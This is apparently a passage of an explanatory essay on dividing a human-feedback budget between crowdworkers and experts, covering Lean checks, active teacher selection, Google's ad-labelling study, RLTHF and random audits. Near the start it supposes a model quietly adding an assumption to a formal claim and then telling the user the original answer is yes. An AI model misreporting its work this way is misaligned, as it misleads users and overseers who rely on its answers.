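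But Lean checks only the formal claim it receives, which may not match the user's question. Suppose a model translates the question about smooth curves into Lean and adds the assumption that the slopes also converge uniformly. With that assumption, the limit does have a slope everywhere. Lean would accept a correct proof, and the model could then tell the user that the answer to the original question is yes.

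Some mismatches can be less obvious. If a formal claim uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0 because natural numbers can't be negative, so a claim that looks like ordinary algebra may mean something else. A claim can also contain contradictory assumptions, which makes its proof worthless because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

A mathematician who knows Lean can look for such mismatches by reading only the formal claim and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof. If this takes her five minutes instead of twenty, the same money pays for four times as many checks. The saving is smaller when the definitions are unfamiliar, and it disappears when nobody can translate the problem into Lean. Some models may be worse at writing formal proofs than informal proofs, so a developer who rewarded only formal proofs could miss correct answers.

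Automatic checks help least when someone draws the wrong conclusion from correct results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested supplied code that could reproduce every result in their papers, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data. Rerunning one agent's code would have confirmed that the few signals it tried didn't work. A reader had to understand the question to see that these results were little evidence about the signals it hadn't tried.

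## Ways to divide a budget between experts and crowdworkers

A developer can buy cheap labels for most outputs and pay experts only where they are likely to make a difference. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* writes this as an optimisation problem. The developer chooses which judge e should answer which question q, so that the trained model does as well as possible on a test, subject to

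Σ c(q, e) ≤ B

where c(q, e) is the price of that judge's answer to that question and B is the budget. Adding up the prices is easy. The hard part is predicting how much an answer will improve the model before anyone has given it.

### An algorithm that decides whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues study this choice in a small artificial setting called the hidden utility bandit. A bandit problem is a choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In their main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers about applications are worth 8 points to her, papers about benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference publishes 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6 points. The second publishes 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. A third averages less than either.

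The program isn't given these scores or percentages, but it is given the price and reliability, β, of each of three professors. Each day it either recommends a conference or has one of the professors judge which of two types of paper is more relevant. It keeps a probability for every possible set of scores and percentages, and updates these probabilities after each answer or paper. Then it simulates the possible results of each action and takes the one with the best expected total. Freedman and colleagues call this method active teacher selection.

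They tested active teacher selection on 20 simulated tasks of this kind, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with methods that explore for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stick with whichever conference looks best, much as a developer using offline RLHF collects all the labels first. Every method usually found the best conference, but active teacher selection earned the most reward over time and estimated the scores most accurately. When the program could choose when to ask but was assigned a random professor, it typically failed to find the best conference. The paper shows this gain in graphs but doesn't give a number for it.

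Choosing the right judge was unusually valuable in this test. One professor answered at random, and with the scores above, the second was right at most 52% of the time and the third almost always. A developer has much less to gain from choosing between a crowdworker who is right 75% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time. The methods that explored first also relied on the second professor, whose answers were close to guesses, so they are a weak comparison.

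The professors' answers were free in this test, apart from the lost day. In another test, where answers had a price, the program asked less often as prices rose, took longer to find the best conference and did slightly worse overall. Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "judges" were COVID-19 tests costing from $1.20 for a symptom survey to $62 for a laboratory test. The method identified the best vaccine while paying for few tests.

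### Why a noisier judge can be more informative

If an applications paper were worth 6 points instead of 8, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 points to 5.0. The program therefore has to learn how much better applications papers are than benchmark papers. A professor who never makes mistakes picks applications papers every time, whether the gap is 1 point or 3, so her choices can't reveal the size of the gap.

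A professor with β = 1 would pick applications 73% of the time if the gap between the options were 1, and 95% of the time if it were 3. About twenty comparisons would be enough to distinguish these two gaps. Her mistakes help us estimate the gap because she makes more of them when the options are close.

This advantage requires a moderate amount of noise. The second professor in the example has a β of only 0.01, and it would take about 40,000 of his comparisons to tell the same two cases apart. In practice, a developer who wants to know how much better one output is than another can ask the expert to rate the difference.

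### Judges who are wrong more often than right

The hidden utility bandit doesn't allow β to be negative. Freedman and colleagues' bounds on the number of questions needed also assume that judges are right more than half the time, an assumption that fails when wrong outputs are persuasive.

Suppose again that 55% of lay readers prefer the false proof about smooth curves to the correct answer. Freedman and colleagues estimate a judge's reliability from P, the probability that she picks the worse of two options:

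β = ln(1/P − 1)

This formula sets the quality gap between the options to 1. With P = 0.55, it gives β = −0.2, which the model rules out. The developer also has to know which option is worse before using the formula. An algorithm that assumes lay readers have a positive β would rate the false proof as better, and this estimate would become more certain as more readers answered. There would then be little reason to pay a mathematician, because the estimate would no longer be uncertain.

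Allowing a negative β for each judge wouldn't solve this, since the same reader may be right on most other questions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let reliability vary with the question. They simulated four judges with different specialities and used their preferences to train programs to balance a pole on a cart and make a figure walk. Asking the most reliable judge for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. These averages come from only five runs, which varied widely, especially on the pole task.

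The researchers set each judge's reliability themselves, so they always knew whom to ask. They point out that nobody has this information about real people. A developer would have to estimate each judge's reliability in every subject, with tests like those suggested earlier for experts. The researchers' judges were also never worse than chance.

### Google's experts and borderline advertisements

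The closest practical example of experts replacing crowdworkers comes from Google's advertising-safety team, which trained language models to recognise ads that break its rules, such as clickbait (Krause and Chang, 2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*).

A language model first labels a large collection of ads from a written description of the rule. The team then groups similar ads and looks for places where a group labelled "clickbait" overlaps with one labelled "benign". It sends experts pairs of very similar ads from these overlaps that have different labels, because these are the ads that most confuse the model. The team uses some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

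Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, because simple percentages can mislead when most ads are harmless. If two people each call 5% of ads clickbait at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 95% of ads, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

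The team trained two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on two tasks. For each size and task, they trained one version on about 100,000 crowd labels and another on roughly 250 to 450 examples that pairs of experts had labelled. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts.

| Task and model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
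| Easier task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model did as well with a few hundred expert-labeled examples as with 100,000 labeled by crowdworkers, while the larger model's agreement rose by 55% to 65%. The number of training examples fell by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

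This could have saved money even at expert prices. At 8 cents each, the price of the simple hate-speech labels mentioned earlier, 100,000 crowd labels cost $8,000. The easier task used about 650 expert-labelled ads for training and testing. With two experts per ad, that is about 1,300 judgements, so the experts would have been cheaper if they charged less than about $6 a judgement.

However, Krause and Chang can't say how much of the gain came from expertise. The expert-trained models also learned from borderline ads, and about 40% of their training examples broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labeled examples. Either difference could have helped without any experts. The team evidently had crowd labels for the borderline ads, because it compared them with the experts' labels, but the post reports no model trained on them. Comparing such a model with the expert-trained ones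 would have separated the effect of choosing better ads from the effect of hiring better judges.

On these ads, the crowd agreed with the experts at 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78. So the experts probably contributed something. But Krause and Chang say expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably, and the creative writing experts discussed earlier reached only 0.41 on a similar scale. In fields where experts disagree that much, a few hundred labels may not be enough.

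The task was also classification, not RLHF. Nobody trained a model to write ads these experts would approve, so the results don't show how reliable the experts' judgements would be under such training.

### What "human feedback" meant in RLTHF

Two other projects divided the labelling between people and AI, and vendors have presented one of them as evidence for hiring experts. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching the results of fully human-labelled data with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

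Their method has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. The method keeps the labels that agree most strongly with the reward model, automatically reverses those that contradict it most strongly, and sends the next most doubtful ones to people to check. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

On HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% with 6% human labels. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. Language models trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF, with another AI model as the judge, they beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the models trained on all the human labels.

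Xu and colleagues took their "human" labels from the two existing datasets and revealed them to the algorithm as if someone had just provided them. They hired no experts. Yet Claru's *Expert RLHF Annotation for Code and Specialized Domains*, a page from a company that sells annotation, claims on the basis of their result that 600 to 700 expert labels can replace 10,000 crowd labels. OwnYourAI, another vendor, describes the 6% to 7% as "human expert feedback".

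Xu and colleagues had also changed many of these labels. Because both datasets contain mistakes, they trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. Each "human" label the algorithm requested could therefore contain information from the whole dataset, including the 93% or 94% it supposedly did without. A developer starting without human labels couldn't make these corrections, so it might save less.

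The corrections improved the models trained on the data, which suggests that they removed more mistakes than they added. Correcting labels this way works when mistakes are random, but if nine out of ten judges prefer a certain kind of persuasive wrong output, the one correct label looks like the mistake, and the reward model may reverse it.

The other project comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by both GPT-4 and crowdworkers from Prolific. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of comparison sent to people, and used it to choose the best mixture without training a model on every candidate. A mixture with about 37% human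 labels outperformed human labels alone.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. Experts could be most useful on the most complex prompts, but Miranda reports no comparison between experts and other crowdworkers.

### Four ways to spend the same $100,000

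Consider a developer who used to pay $100,000 for 200,000 comparisons of short programs at $0.50 each. With a fourfold saving, 50,000 crowd labels do the same work for $25,000, which leaves $75,000. Suppose that the 50,000 pairs are of three kinds:

- 40,000 ordinary pairs, on which 80% of crowdworkers pick the better program
- 7,500 uncertain pairs, on which crowdworkers split about evenly
- 2,500 misleading pairs, on which 80% of crowdworkers pick a persuasive wrong program

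These proportions are invented. The expert prices are the earlier estimates of $20.83 for a ten-minute label and $104 for a fifty-minute review.

| Use of the $100,000 | Crowd labels | Expert judgements | Misleading pairs an expert sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on every pair | None | 4,800 labels | 240 |
| Experts on uncertain pairs | 50,000 | 3,600 labels | None |
| Expert audits of random crowd-approved programs | 50,000 | 720 reviews | 36 |
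| More time for the same crowdworkers | 50,000, with four times as long for each | None | None |

**Experts on every pair.** If experts label every pair, the developer can afford less than a tenth as many pairs. About 3,840 of the 4,800 expert labels go to ordinary pairs, where cheap labels would have been good enough. This option makes more sense in a field such as research mathematics, where a crowd might be misled on most questions.

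**Experts on uncertain pairs.** The developer can have experts label almost half of the uncertain pairs, but the benefit depends on why the crowd was split. An expert's label adds much more when one program has a bug that only an expert would notice than when the two programs are about equally good. Crowd votes look the same in both cases, so the developer should first have several experts label the same small sample of uncertain pairs and check whether they agree.

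Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also work worse with real people than in simulations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that its selection method usually matched or beat the alternatives with simulated judges. With real crowd labels, none of the methods tested did better with selected comparisons than with random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's labels may have combined several sets of preferences. The tasks involved controlling simulated movement, so the result may not carry over to language models.

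One option is to give the same crowdworkers more time. Spending the full $100,000 on 50,000 crowd labels raises the pay per label from $0.50 to $2, which covers twelve minutes of work instead of three at the same hourly rate. This could help judges who know how to find an error but have to hurry. For example, Wen and colleagues' judges could have used more time to search the reading passages for the invented quotations.

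Extra time is much less useful when the judge doesn't know what to look for. A lay reader could spend an hour on the false proof about smooth curves without finding step six suspicious. Research may even make her more confident in the wrong answer, as it did for some participants in Recchia and colleagues' study.

The case for better labels over more labels is stronger. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their starting data led to almost no improvement in their reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. Before hiring experts, a developer could have two groups of crowdworkers review the same few hundred programs with known bugs, giving one group three minutes per program and the other twelve. If the group with more time catches most of the bugs, the developer may not need experts for that kind of program.

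### Errors that uncertainty doesn't reveal

Sending experts the pairs that the reward model is uncertain about misses all 2,500 misleading pairs in the example. Since 80% of crowdworkers pick the wrong program, a reward model trained on their labels gives that program about an 80% chance of winning, which is as confident as its predictions for ordinary pairs. The predictions of the 100 heads in the DeepMind algorithm would tend to agree on the misleading pairs too.

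Google's process could have the same blind spot. It sends experts ads from places where the first model's labels conflict. If that model labels every ad of a certain harmful type as benign, there is no conflict, and the experts may never see those ads. The test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it used ads chosen in the same way.

In a random audit, an expert checks a random sample of the programs the crowd approved, regardless of how confident anyone was. Since 5% of all pairs are misleading, 720 audits would include about 36 of them. Experts would see 240 if they labelled every pair, but an audit gives them fifty minutes instead of ten for each check, and the developer keeps the crowd's 50,000 labels.

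Audits are most useful when the developer acts on the results. Suppose the developer spends $25,000 on 240 audits and the expert finds twelve misleading pairs. If most of the wrong programs pass simple tests but fail on large inputs, the developer can search the other pairs for programs with the same weakness. The remaining $50,000 pays for 2,400 expert labels on the pairs this search finds. If half of those pairs are misleading, experts will see 1,200 more misleading pairs, five times as many as if they had labelled every pair. They can also work faster, because they know what to look for.

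Adding these 1,200 expert labels to the crowd's would still leave most of the labels on misleading pairs wrong. The crowd gave 2,000 wrong labels and 500 right ones on these pairs, so even if every expert label is correct, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 2,000 to 1,700. The developer has to remove the crowd's labels on these pairs or give the experts' labels more weight.

Xu and colleagues found that such steps greatly improved accuracy. They repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without either step, the same number of human labels raised it to only 75.8%.

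Their method also includes a small audit, in which people check fewer than 0.1% of the labels that the reward model is confident about. For the quarter of HH-RLHF used in most of their experiments, that is at most about 40 labels. The audit would reveal if GPT-4o had badly misunderstood the task, but if 5% of the confident labels were wrong, people would disagree with only about two of the 40, which a developer could easily dismiss as ordinary mistakes.

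More audits can detect rarer errors. If an expert who misses nothing checks 300 random programs and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A sample of 240 programs has a 9% chance of containing no example of an error that affects 1% of programs, and a 79% chance if the error affects 0.1%. Training can make a rare error common if judges approve it, so the developer should audit the current model's outputs at the start and after each stage of training.

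Experts also miss errors. If an auditor catches only 29% of single serious errors, the rate calculated earlier for journal reviewers, she will find three or four of the twelve misleading pairs. She may catch fewer if she knows that the crowd approved every program she sees, because clinicians often defer to a recommendation. The developer can mix in programs that the crowd rejected and hide the crowd's verdicts from her.

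A team can also plant programs with known bugs among those an expert reviews to measure how many errors she misses. If she catches 60% of the planted bugs and finds errors in 3% of the crowd-approved programs, the true error rate is about 5%. It is higher if training has produced errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones.
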